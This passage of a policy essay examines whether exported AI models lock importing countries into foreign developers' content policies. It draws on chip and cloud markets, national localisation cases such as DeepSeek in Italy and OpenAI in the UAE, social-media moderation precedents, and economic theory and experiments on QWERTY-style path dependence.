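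By June 2026, Brookings was describing the United States as out of China's AI chip market. In the same month, Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba still trained models on American chips in third countries. That looks more like need than lock-in, because the companies use these chips for lack of anything as good and would presumably stop when Chinese chips caught up. But China is a poor guide to other importers, because a country with no chip industry and few engineers would find it much harder to follow Google's example.

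### American chips, Chinese models

Dependence on hardware does not necessarily carry values with it. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) shows that countries that rely on American data centres often do not end up with American models. American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than half of the cloud market. Some of that capacity goes to *inference providers*, companies that run models for other people, and many of them offer Chinese models because their customers want them. In November 2026, at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offered DeepSeek's latest model. Nvidia also publishes material that helps companies run Chinese models on its chips.

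Some of the money also goes to China. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months to negotiate a commercial agreement. In August 2026 Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of what they would earn from K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). American hardware exports can therefore help pay for the next Chinese model.

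Together AI runs K3's weights on its own chips in the United States, so it chooses the filters, but any refusals that Moonshot trained into the weights remain. A reseller only forwards requests, so if Moonshot runs the model, it could still filter them, though it chose not to in Spörer's test of an earlier Kimi model. None of this depends on who made the chips. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* points out that nothing stops a buyer of American chips from running models from elsewhere.

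Washington has some leverage over this trade. In November 2026 it restricted remote access to advanced chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). That rule targets Chinese companies that use the chips remotely, so it does not appear to affect an American host that runs a Chinese model for its own customers. A future rule could forbid American hosts to offer such models. Customers who wanted to keep using them could then download the weights and run them elsewhere, which would be inconvenient for a ministry and perhaps impossible for a small firm.

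### When a bundle would fix the choice of model

Hardware can still decide the model if the seller ties the two together. The layers differ in how likely this is.

| Layer | What makes leaving expensive | Does it fix the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Money already spent; software written for one kind of chip | Only with an exclusive contract, or chips designed around one developer's models |
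| Rented cloud | Spending commitments; charges for moving data out | Only if the cloud company leaves other models out |
| Model output alone | Testing and adjusting instructions | No, this is the easiest layer to change |
| Software with a built-in assistant | Staff habits; a contract for the whole suite | Usually, and the vendor picks the model |
| Agents with stored working knowledge | Memory and processes that other agents cannot use | Yes, if the platform accepts only its owner's models |

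Leicht describes two ways to tie a data centre to a developer's models. The contract can require the buyer to use only those models, or the developer can supply chips so well suited to its own models that others run inefficiently on them. Google already makes such chips, and OpenAI is developing some with the chip company Broadcom. Both methods conflict with many governments' wish for a supply of AI that no foreigner can cut off. The more tightly a developer binds a customer, the harder it is to present the deal as giving the customer sovereignty. Rhodium Group reports that governments' wish for a secure supply grew after Anthropic had to withdraw its Fable 5 model under American export controls, and that this wish has made open-weight models more attractive. The American export programme does not impose such a tie, since buyers need not take a whole package.

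A ministry can get an AI assistant by default when it renews its office software, whether or not anybody compared models. The ministry then depends on the vendor, and the vendor could replace the model behind the assistant.

Agents may create the strongest dependence. Narayanan and Kapur say Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, is perhaps the first product from a major AI company meant to work like a colleague. An agent that has worked with every team accumulates information that nobody wrote down. If that information can't be transferred, the agent becomes, in their words, an employee who "effectively cannot be fired". They also expect organisations to resist such products for this reason.

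### If easy switching is only a phase

An advocate of early deployment can accept that models are easy to replace today and still expect lock-in later. Better models now appear every few months, so customers have frequent reasons to switch. Some companies also sell subscriptions below cost. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) describes what economists call "invest then harvest", in which a seller accepts losses to win customers, then profits from them once they can no longer leave easily. On this view, an exporter that gives its AI away in the 2020s will profit from those customers in the 2030s.

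Narayanan and Kapur expect slower progress to have the opposite effect, because models would become even more alike and price competition even harsher. Both predictions can be right, since one is about whether customers stay and the other is about what suppliers can charge. Suppose a ministry could switch models for 60,000 and would then save 30,000 a year. If it looks two years ahead and uses a discount rate of 5%, the savings are worth about 55,800, so it stays. The supplier can't exploit this much, because a price rise of 2,300 a year would make the ministry leave. But until a better model appears, the ministry stays and the supplier's content policy stays in place. A switching cost too small to earn a supplier much profit could therefore preserve a foreign developer's rules, though only where officials hardly mind them, since the ministry would switch if being rid of the rules were worth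 2,300 a year to it.

The argument is stronger for agents, because they become harder to replace the more they are used. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) predicts that organisations that let agents write their software will come to depend on one provider's interfaces, on the context its agents have stored and on the skills of staff who know its tools. For individuals, *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) predicts that years of shared history will make it hard to change assistants, and that a right to take one's data elsewhere would weaken the effect. Narayanan and Kapur also want rules on portability before this dependence becomes entrenched. They agree with the first-mover camp that early decisions matter, but they mean decisions about contracts, data formats and who keeps the records. A ministry that gets those wrong could be unable to replace an agent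 even though the supplier remains free to change the model inside it, as OpenAI was with GPT-4o.

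## The case that the importing country sets the values

DeepSeek made the first country-specific version of its chatbot for Italy. The country's competition authority had accused the Chinese company of failing to warn users properly about *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact. In January 2026, after months of negotiation, DeepSeek agreed to show its warnings and terms of service in Italian and to try to reduce hallucinations, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). It risked a fine of up to €10 million if it did not make the changes within 120 days. At the end of April, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) confirmed that permanent warnings in Italian appeared below the chat window and that the French developer Mistral had made similar commitments.

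Italians kept the same Chinese system, but Italian law changed how the system treated them. People who hold the third view of exported AI expect this to be normal. They can accept that the first models to arrive may stay for decades, because they think local law, procurement terms and commercial pressure will change the rules those models follow.

Italy's demands extended to the model's training. The lawyers' network GALA reports that DeepSeek's commitments cover training with question-and-answer pairs and reinforcement learning, as well as a preference for reputable sources when the chatbot looks things up. However, the dispute was about accuracy, which DeepSeek had its own reasons to improve, not about what the chatbot refuses to say about China. Fang Liang of the consultancy Concordia AI told The Star that new warnings are easy to add, but the technical improvements are harder to guarantee.

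### What governments mean by sovereignty

Many governments now say they want AI sovereignty, but they mean different things by it. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) collects some of their statements. Honduras spoke of "national ownership" and "technological independence" when it launched its sovereign AI platform in November 2025, although the Californian company MeetKai deployed the infrastructure with the state telephone company. Britain's AI minister wants the state to have "strategic leverage" to ensure access. In February 2026, delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration that defined sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign platforms.

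These governments are also spending money. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) counts nearly 130 government-backed sovereign AI projects in more than 50 countries by January 2026, up from about 40 projects in 30 countries in 2024. India subsidises computing power for local developers and funds models for Indian languages, but it still relies heavily on American chips.

The Trump administration has adopted the word too. Chavez reads its statements as offering partners control "at the point of deployment". Partners would decide how to configure an AI system and which rules govern its use, while the chips, the strongest models and much of the cloud would remain American. On this reading, the exporter itself comes close to stating the third view. The offer is also in tension with the aim, in Trump's export order, of spreading American governance models.

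But most of what importers ask for has little to do with a model's values. Of the six pressures that Chavez finds behind sovereign AI projects, only the wish to preserve national languages and culture directly concerns what a model says. Another, oversight under national law, concerns governance norms. The other four are about protecting data, keeping services running, developing local industry and avoiding dependence on one supplier. Leicht advises "middle powers" (countries with some weight but no leading AI developer) to import the best models and guard against three risks: that a supplier might raise its prices, ration its computing power or cut them off. A government could protect itself against all three without changing the model's content policy.

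Procurement rules reflect the same priorities. The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework has an objective for data and AI, but Chavez explains that it ties sovereignty to reducing dependence on technology from outside the EU. A rule like this gives a ministry a reason to choose a European supplier, but it does not require an American supplier to change its model's answers.

A government that wants changes may struggle to negotiate them. Leicht points out that customers who buy standard access or subscriptions have little room to bargain and usually cannot enforce the conditions they care about. He recommends "compute for access", in which a country helps to provide data centres in return for a long-term agreement with the developer. Such an agreement could include terms on content, though that is not why he proposes it.

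### How a supplier changes a closed model for one country

The simplest method is to add system instructions. The chain of command in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a "system" level, between the company's fixed rules and developers' instructions, that only OpenAI can write to. OpenAI could add a rule there for every conversation in one country, and no ministry or citizen in that country could override it. A ministry that wanted such a rule in the public version of ChatGPT would have to persuade OpenAI to add it or require it by law.

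The supplier can also filter requests or answers by the user's location. xAI did this in January 2026 after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia soon followed, the first countries to do so (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). On 14 January, xAI announced that it would stop Grok from producing such images in places where they are illegal (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*).

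*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that X, the social network that offers Grok, stopped altering photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It made this change worldwide, but it stopped generating new images of that kind only where they are illegal. So a few importing countries may have helped to change an American company's worldwide policy, though they had a lot of help from investigations by Britain and the EU and an inquiry by California.

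A third method is to train a separate version, as OpenAI is doing for the government of the United Arab Emirates. According to Albergotti, it is using *post-training*, the later and cheaper stage that shapes how a trained model responds, for example to make better use of the Arabic it has already learned. Repeating all of the model's training would cost too much. The general version of ChatGPT would remain available in the country, with limits where Emirati law prohibits certain content.

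Lastly, a government can put its demands in a contract with a supplier, but such a contract need not change the model. In November 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement with Chile that the American export programme supports. It covers the use of AI in public administration, training for civil servants and help for start-ups. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* that the agreement is not binding, commits no investment and leaves the details for later. Chile could still ask for changes to ChatGPT's rules, but that is not among the agreement's announced aims.

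### What OpenAI says it will not change

OpenAI has published "red-line principles" that apply wherever anyone uses its models, and on paper no government can buy an exemption. The company says it will not allow its models to be used for violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or for manipulation, targeted exclusion or eroding people's participation in civic life. It also promises to protect privacy.

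OpenAI makes further promises for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. It says users should have easy access to reliable safety information, and that it will never use system messages in these products to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. Its promise to tell users about legally required omissions applies to each affected answer, and it says it will identify any added information in the same way.

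The first of two exceptions that matter a great deal to importers is for "legal compliance". Under the Model Spec, localisation cannot override OpenAI's binding rules except where the law requires it. A government that only asks for a different answer about its history should therefore be refused, but one that passes a law may get the relevant passage removed, with a notice to the user. This policy favours governments that can pass speech laws easily.

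The second exception is for organisations. OpenAI encourages developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT accounts to follow the consumer promises, but does not require them to. If the Emirati government's version falls into this category, nobody has to tell its users what is missing. The red lines would still apply, but it is hard to say whether a chatbot that steers officials towards the monarchy's views would count as manipulation, and OpenAI would be judging a customer it wants to keep.

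OpenAI gives them this freedom partly because it expects developers who restrict their users too much to lose those users to competitors. That expectation is reasonable for shopping assistants but much less so for a state, because a citizen who dislikes the tax office's chatbot has no other tax office to use.

### What happened to American speech rules abroad

Social media is the closest precedent for an exported content policy. For *The New Governors* (2018), the legal scholar Kate Klonick interviewed the executives who created the moderation systems of YouTube and Facebook. She found that they started from American ideas about free speech, along with a sense of corporate responsibility and a commercial need to satisfy users. In December 2006, two videos of Saddam Hussein's execution appeared on YouTube, and both broke its rules. Nicole Wong, an American free-speech lawyer who ran YouTube's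 content policy, and her team kept the video of the hanging for its historical value but removed the one of his corpse as gratuitous violence. Klonick mentions no Iraqi institution taking part in the decision.

Germany was among the first democracies to push back. Its parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) in June 2017, and the law took full effect in January 2018. It required large platforms to let users report illegal content, handle their complaints and publish reports. Companies that systematically failed to do so risked fines of up to €50 million, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG.

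Facebook responded by keeping its own rules and checking posts against German law second. It first checked a reported post against its Community Standards, which "apply to content worldwide" (Facebook, *NetzDG Transparency Report*, 2018), and removed the post if it broke them. If the post broke only German law, Facebook might block it in Germany. Meta (2023) still described this procedure. In 2018, Facebook also had about 2,000 people in Essen and Berlin checking content, and the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that they were looking for breaches of Facebook's own standards.

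In the law's first six months, users sent Twitter about 265,000 complaints and YouTube 215,000, but Facebook only 1,704, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law*. Germany's justice ministry blamed Facebook's complaint form, which was complicated and hard to find. The Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns against extremist content, argued that companies preferred their own standards because removals under those standards carried less legal risk. It also found that the law had not changed Google's or Twitter's behaviour much. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* concludes that the law might have made platforms remove hate speech faster, but that their reports contain too little information to be sure.

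The third view does, however, gain some support from Facebook's statement that its worldwide standards often matched what German law prohibits. If German pressure made the company tighten those standards, Germany would have changed the rules for everyone, but the removals would still appear in the records as Facebook's own choice. The evidence here does not establish how often that happened. Anupam Chander, whose work Klonick cites, concluded in 2012 that regulators and others in many countries already shared power over Facebook.

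The EU's Digital Services Act, in force since November 2022 (*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, 2023), has largely replaced NetzDG. The Act requires platforms to explain each restriction to the person affected. The explanation must give the facts, the legal or contractual ground, whether automation was used and how the user can seek redress (*Record Sufficiency*, 2026). Platforms also send these explanations to a public database, so researchers can see whose rules the companies say they are applying.

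*Automated Transparency* (2024) analysed early entries and found that 99.8% of the decisions rested on the platforms' own terms of service, not on law. This is weaker evidence that the companies' rules survived than the 99.8% figure suggests. More than half of those decisions came from Google Shopping, most often because a seller had put promotional text over a product image, which has nothing to do with American ideas about speech. Terms of service can also contain local law. Nearly 8% of Amazon's decisions under its terms cited German laws on packaging and electronic waste.

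X appears to be an exception, because *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found that X labelled all of its decisions as concerning illegal content. But *Automated Transparency* shows that X gave adult content as the ground for 47% of the posts it called illegal, and most adult content is legal in the EU, so X may have filled in the form differently from other platforms.

The EU's clearest effect has been on procedure. Users now have a right to reasons and a way to object, although the reasons can lack detail. In the early entries, Facebook gave the same one-sentence reason for every breach of its terms, and most platforms wrote their reasons only in English. The companies still write most of the rules and usually apply them across the European Economic Area rather than country by country.

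India and Turkey have relied more on orders to block particular posts and accounts. In February 2021, during large protests by farmers, India's government ordered Twitter to block a long list of accounts. Twitter said it had withheld some of them, only within India, and had not acted against the accounts of journalists, activists and politicians. Just before Turkey's general election in May 2023, Twitter said it had restricted some content in Turkey to keep the service available there, and that the content remained visible elsewhere. These orders could matter a great deal to a protester or a candidate, but they did not change Twitter's general rules.

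On social media, the importing country mostly added exceptions, and the exporter's rules covered everything else. The same may happen with chatbots because a chatbot has to respond somehow, whereas a platform can hide a post and leave the rest of the page unchanged. National law may prohibit some content in answers, but it rarely specifies how to weigh two sides of a land dispute or how bluntly to advise a teenager. The developer settles those questions in training unless the government pays for a separate version.

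### Which importers can get their way

The UAE has unusual means of getting one, so what it obtains is a poor guide to what Chile or Honduras could. G42, OpenAI's partner on the government's version, is an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman is the president's brother. The investment firm MGX, which G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Albergotti reports that Emirati money could prove crucial as OpenAI seeks another $50 billion. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reports that the UAE is one of only three regions, along with the United States and Europe, where customers can have OpenAI's models process their requests locally.

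The EU's position is less secure than its large market and strong laws suggest. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) expects any American administration to use access to the best models as "a carrot and stick" while American companies stay ahead. Washington could, for example, offer restricted technology only to countries that buy the rest of the American stack. European officials might then hesitate to fine an American developer over its content rules.

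A smaller country can block a service, and the Grok case suggests that this works best when several do it at once. The Philippines imposed its own block on 16 January 2026 and lifted it five days later, according to ContentAsia. But eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* reported that people in both countries could still use the chatbot. A block is also a poor way to get detailed changes. A country can use one to show a company that it will not accept sexualised images, but cannot easily use one to object to how a model describes the country's independence movement.

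Many importing countries never ask for changes. If the Italian version was DeepSeek's first for any country, no other country had obtained one in the year after the R1 model made the company famous, including Belarus, where DeepSeek led the market. Until Italy acted, even Italians could read the terms of service only in English or Chinese. The new warnings are for people who are in Italy or write in Italian. Speakers of a smaller language who have no regulator pressing their case will probably wait much longer, and until then they get whatever the developer chose for everyone.

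When a government does take control, its citizens may not benefit. Italy's warnings help people judge what a chatbot tells them. The Emirati restrictions could keep people from learning things their government doesn't want them to know. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of gay rights, where ChatGPT might tell a user that asking about gay rights breaks the law. In each case the importing country sets the values, but in the last two this means the government sets them, and some citizens might prefer the American defaults.

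Albergotti himself expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media. Users can get around a model's restrictions, and open-weight models are becoming small enough to run on a phone. Dissidents could retrain one to criticise the ruler and pass it around. If retraining can remove the original developer's rules, neither the exporter nor the importing government would then control its output.

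## Economic theory and laboratory tests of whether an early lead lasts

A country that can't rewrite a foreign model's rules has more to fear from keeping that model for decades, so it needs to know whether the first model to arrive will stay when better ones appear. Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether early technologies keep their lead over better ones, and their usual example is the typewriter keyboard.

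### Why typists kept QWERTY

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David traces the QWERTY keyboard to an effort to reduce jamming in early typewriters. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars, the arms that carry the letters, tended to clash when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout.

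Only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters existed in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Some rivals had no typebars to jam, and their "Ideal" keyboard had a row of ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as better engineering was removing the original reason for it.

David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY layout from the beginning. The first of his three conditions is *technical interrelatedness*, which means that the parts of a system must fit together. A typewriter was worth little to an office that could not hire somebody who knew its keys. The second is *increasing returns to common use*. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn the layout, which in turn gave offices more reason to buy them. The third is investment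 that is hard to reverse. Typists could not easily retrain, but manufacturers could cheaply rearrange their keys, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

David adds that expectations can magnify a small lead, because buyers who expect a system to win will choose it and so help it win. If he is right, official talk of a coming American or Chinese AI standard can help that standard win. But he cautions that the story does not establish how much of the world works this way.

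Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, denies that the layout was an accident. He worked out which letters were neighbours inside an 1896 Remington and counted how often those pairs occur in *A Tale of Two Cities*. With QWERTY, a pair that might jam came up about once in 860 words, compared with once in 14 for an alphabetical keyboard and once in 27 for the Dvorak keyboard, a rival from the 1930s. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, call QWERTY's inefficiency a misconception. The count shows that Sholes solved the jamming problem very well, but it is weaker evidence against David's main point, that typists kept the layout after jamming was no longer a problem.

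### How large a lead has to be

The economist Brian Arthur modeled this kind of story in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and the model became famous in the version he published in 1989. Two technologies, A and B, compete, and nobody owns either. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, choose once and keep their choice. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each adopter makes the technology they choose more valuable to later adopters.

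Take a person who prefers B. Let b be what B is worth to her before anyone else has adopted it, and a the lower value she puts on A. Each earlier adopter adds s to the value of the technology that adopter chose. If nA people have adopted A and nB have adopted B, she chooses A when

a + s × nA > b + s × nB

which rearranges to

nA − nB > (b − a)/s

Someone who prefers B will choose A once A's lead in adopters exceeds the gap in her preferences divided by the benefit per extra adopter. With a gap of 10 and a benefit of 0.5, the threshold is 20. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, people who prefer B join those who prefer A in choosing it, so A's lead can only grow. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes this threshold as a point of no return, and B has one too.

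Until one side crosses its threshold, the lead goes up and down at random, like the score in a long series of coin tosses. One technology is certain to win eventually, but knowing people's preferences is not enough to predict which. This partly supports the case for early deployment, because a lead can become permanent. But the first few sales don't guarantee that, and how much a head start helps depends on s. The table uses standard random-walk mathematics, with the preference gap fixed at 10 for both groups.

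| Benefit per extra adopter | Lead that must be exceeded | Average number of adopters before that happens, from a level start | A's chance of winning with a head start of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | Over 400 | About 74% |
| 0.05 | 200 | About 40,000 | About 52% |
| 0.005 | 2,000 | About 4 million | About 50% |
| 0 | No lead is enough | Never | Neither side wins |

In the last row, everyone follows their own preference, and the two technologies split the market. Arthur notes that they can also share it if the benefits of adoption level off.

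Language models probably belong near the bottom of the table, since users gain little directly from each other. Smith's cycle of investment, in which revenue pays for more data centres, would raise s somewhat. But a supplier can spend that revenue on better models for everyone, so its worldwide sales would matter more than a lead in any one country.

The assumption that people choose only once also fits AI models badly, because suppliers retire models and customers must then choose again. Suppose A leads by 100 adopters and B improves for everybody. If the benefit per adopter is 0.5, A's lead is worth 50, and B must improve by more than 40 to win back even the people who prefer it. If the benefit is 0.05, the lead is worth only 5, and those people never left B. A lead therefore protects a weaker product only where the benefit per adopter is large or rivals improve slowly. Feng, Jiang and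 colleagues, in *First- or Second-Mover Advantage?*, likewise put the follower's rate of improvement first among the conditions that decide whether entering a platform market early is an advantage.

### Whether anyone could have done better

In third-degree path dependence, people pass up a better path that they know about and could take. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that this is at all common. David's article seemed to offer an example. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work.

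The evidence for that claim was poor. The economic historian Douglas Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis showed in 1990 that the experiments were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies giving Dvorak an advantage of 2% to 6% at most. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, puts the advantage at about 10%. In another test, described in a passage from their article that a commenter quotes in MetaFilter's *Goodbye QWERTY Hello PY*, ten government typists needed more than 25 days of training, four hours a day, to regain their old speed. Puffert accepts Liebowitz and Margolis's conclusion that switching would cost more than it gained.

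In a second version of Arthur's model, everyone has the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 to each of its first ten adopters, and its value rises by 1 with every further ten. Technology B starts at 4 but rises by 3. B would catch up after 30 adoptions and then overtake A, but each newcomer compares only the current values and chooses A, so B never gets started. Liebowitz and Margolis also object that real technologies often have owners who can see further ahead than these adopters. B's owner could match A's starting value by paying the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each, for a total of 90. Over a hundred adopters, B is worth 1,750 in total and A only 1,450, so B's owner has a good chance of recovering the money. A's owner could offer subsidies too, but would have less to gain from winning.

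Subsidised AI exports are a real case of this remedy, which works as long as the supplier with the better product can afford the bigger subsidy. But a government that pays for market share out of taxes can outbid a better rival. The subsidy could then lock in the worse product, which is the outcome Liebowitz and Margolis expect it to prevent.

Their best evidence is the video recorder. Sony started selling its Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. VHS machines arrived in the summer of 1977 with a longer playing time and were outselling Betamax within months. By 1983 Betamax had 12% of the world market. But Puffert describes research by Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and shops increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so. VHS's lead therefore reinforced itself, even though Sony's earlier lead had not lasted. An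 AI exporter might similarly lose to a better product in the first years and then find the market much harder to win back.

David replied in papers from 1997 and 2000, which Puffert summarises, that the idea of third-degree path dependence is incoherent and that his critics had misunderstood the dispute. Puffert argues that lock-in is most interesting when people must choose before anyone can know which path is better, so showing that they made no avoidable mistake does not count against it. He cites Robin Cowan's study of the light-water nuclear reactor, a submarine design that spread to power stations during the Cold War because demonstrating peaceful nuclear technology mattered more politically than finding the best reactor. Engineers then gained experience with it, which made it the sensible choice for the next station. A race to export AI could produce the same sort of result without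 anyone acting foolishly.

Puffert also gives a possible example of a remediable error. British railways carried coal in small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although one historian estimates that modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Collieries owned many of the wagons, and regulation obliged the railways either to carry them at set rates or to compensate the owners. The problem lasted until the state nationalised both industries. Puffert is unsure that the error was remediable, because nobody has worked out what an earlier reform would have cost. But legal rights that had developed around the wagons did much to keep them in use, and a procurement law written around one supplier's AI could likewise help keep that AI in use.

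### Sixty markets in a laboratory

Historical cases are hard to judge because nobody can rerun them with a different product in the lead. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, tried to make this kind of comparison with 80 paid volunteers in groups of four. Each group had two players of each of two types, rather like buyers and sellers. A player earned more on a platform with more of the other type and fewer of their own. Each market lasted 15 periods. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was open for the first five periods. Then a second opened, and players chose between the two in each remaining period.

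In one version of the game, each player earned 9 points a period after fees if all four used the better platform and 7 if all four used the worse one. A player alone on either platform earned 1. A group on the worse platform therefore had a reason to move, but no player wanted to move alone.

Hossain and Morgan write that their subjects "never got stuck on the inferior platform" in "sixty iterations", in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?*. The iterations appear to be complete markets, since 20 groups playing three markets each would make sixty. When the better platform arrived second and cost more to use, it reached 90% of the market in four periods, according to HKUST (2010), Hossain's university at the time. The two economists concluded that the danger of a QWERTY effect lies mostly "in the minds of theorists".

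Bozzo (2009), an economist, objects that the experiment did not test the theory. In Arthur's model, the benefits grow with every past adoption and people arrive in random order. In the experiment, payoffs depended only on where the four players were in that period, and every period had exactly two players of each type. The experiment also left out David's third condition, because players could change platforms every period without losing anything they had built up, so the head start created no lasting investment like a typist's training.

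The result is fragile even within this kind of experiment. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with Norwegian students and got the same outcome. They then changed one number in each payoff table. In the game described above, a player who was on the worse platform with both players of the other type, but without the competitor of their own type, now received 24 points before fees instead of 13. That arrangement is *off the equilibrium path*, meaning that it should not last, because the absent competitor would earn more by joining. According to standard theory, the change should have made no difference, but coordination collapsed. When the worse platform had the head start in this game, the better one had less than 30% of the market over the last ten periods. Heggedal and Helland think players simply returned to choices that had earned them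 high payoffs before.

This was not lock-in either, because the groups never settled on the worse platform. In the final markets with the changed payoffs, players switched 27% of the time from one period to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. A head start for the worse platform did make players less likely to choose the better one later, by about 11 percentage points with the changed payoffs and 9 with the original ones, although the second figure is less certain. An effect of that size is useful to an exporter, but it is far too small to keep a country on the same system for a generation.

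A later experiment comes closer to a government's position because its players could not undo their choices. Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin (2016), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, found that players readily followed others to a new platform but were more reluctant to go first than theory predicts. If ministries behave the same way, they could stay with an incumbent for a while just because each is waiting for another to leave first.

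### Models, agents and data centres under David's conditions

David's conditions are easier to apply to AI than the results of the laboratory games, because the conditions are things one can look for in a particular ministry.

| | Language model alone | Agent platform | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the parts fit together? | Loosely; software sends text and gets text back | Tightly, if memory and tools work on only one platform | Tightly among chips, software and networking, loosely with the model |
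| Does common use add value? | A little, through shared tools and derivative models | Perhaps, through plugins and experienced staff | Yes, through software written for a widely used chip |
| Is the investment hard to reverse? | Mostly not; staff must test their instructions again | Increasingly, as the agent stores working knowledge | Yes, because the buyer pays at the start |

The agent platform most resembles the typing office, because the knowledge it stores may be as hard to move as a typist's skill. A language model that a ministry reaches through a simple connection does not strongly meet any of the three conditions. This is consistent with how quickly developers on OpenRouter abandoned Meta's models.

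Data centres are harder to classify. An owner will keep using chips it has already paid for, but Puffert calls this kind of persistence trivial because it ends when the equipment wears out. The persistence lasts longer if the owner replaces equipment piece by piece and each new part has to fit the old ones, as when a railway keeps its gauge because it never replaces all its track and trains at once.

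The typewriter also shows that a standard can win without its first supplier keeping its customers. Once rival manufacturers offered QWERTY, a typist could leave Remington without having to relearn how to type. AI companies similarly make switching easier when they import users' saved memories from rival products or support each other's plugins.

### When the contested quality is a value

In the experiments, the inferior platform was the one that paid everybody less, and keyboards were compared by typing speed. Content policies have no measure that everyone accepts. A model that refuses to discuss an opposition party helps the ruling party and harms the opposition, while a clerk who only wants a table reformatted may never notice. Liebowitz and Margolis call a change efficient if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers. Researchers can at least attempt that calculation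 for a slow keyboard. For a political refusal, they would first have to decide how much weight to give the government's wish for silence against a citizen's wish to know, and people disagree about exactly that.

So even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right that markets rarely get stuck with inferior products, a market could still settle on an AI model whose values many of its users dislike. The first version of Arthur's model, which has two kinds of adopter, describes this better than the second. In the first version, neither technology is best for everyone, and half the adopters get the one they liked less, whichever wins. Puffert points out that rival firms can lose out even when the outcome isn't inefficient, and this applies at least as well to people who have to live with another country's rules on speech.

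The result of the tipping formula also depends on whose preferences go into it. Suppose an official mildly dislikes a foreign model's content policy, so the gap is 1. With a benefit of 0.5 per adopter, she accepts the model once its lead exceeds 2. Citizens who use her ministry's chatbot might put the gap at 100, which would raise the threshold to 200, but they do not choose the model. A foreign content policy is therefore most likely to spread where the people who buy the model care little about it, even if the people who use it care a lot.

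Strong disagreement between buyers can keep a market from tipping to one supplier. *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) found that markets tipped to the more efficient platform even where theory allowed two to survive. Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (2012) describes the exception, which occurred when the difference between what the two types of player wanted outweighed the difference in quality between the platforms. Governments with firm and conflicting demands about what a model may say could keep several suppliers in business for the same reason.

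In Arthur's model and in all these experiments, people have to use a technology unchanged, but typewriter buyers outside the English-speaking world could get modified keyboards. French keyboards swapped A with Q and Z with W, and German ones swapped Y with Z. Kay finds that these changes kept letters that often occur together in French or German from jamming, while most of the other keys stayed where Sholes and Remington's mechanics had put them.

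## International contests over railway gauge, television and mobile networks

A French typist could use a rearranged keyboard without affecting anyone in Germany, but a train cannot continue onto track of a different *gauge* (the distance between the rails) unless somebody changes its wheels or moves its load to another train. Countries that imported railways, and later television and mobile networks, therefore had to consider what their neighbours used as well as what they wanted themselves.

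### From a coal tramway to half the world's railways

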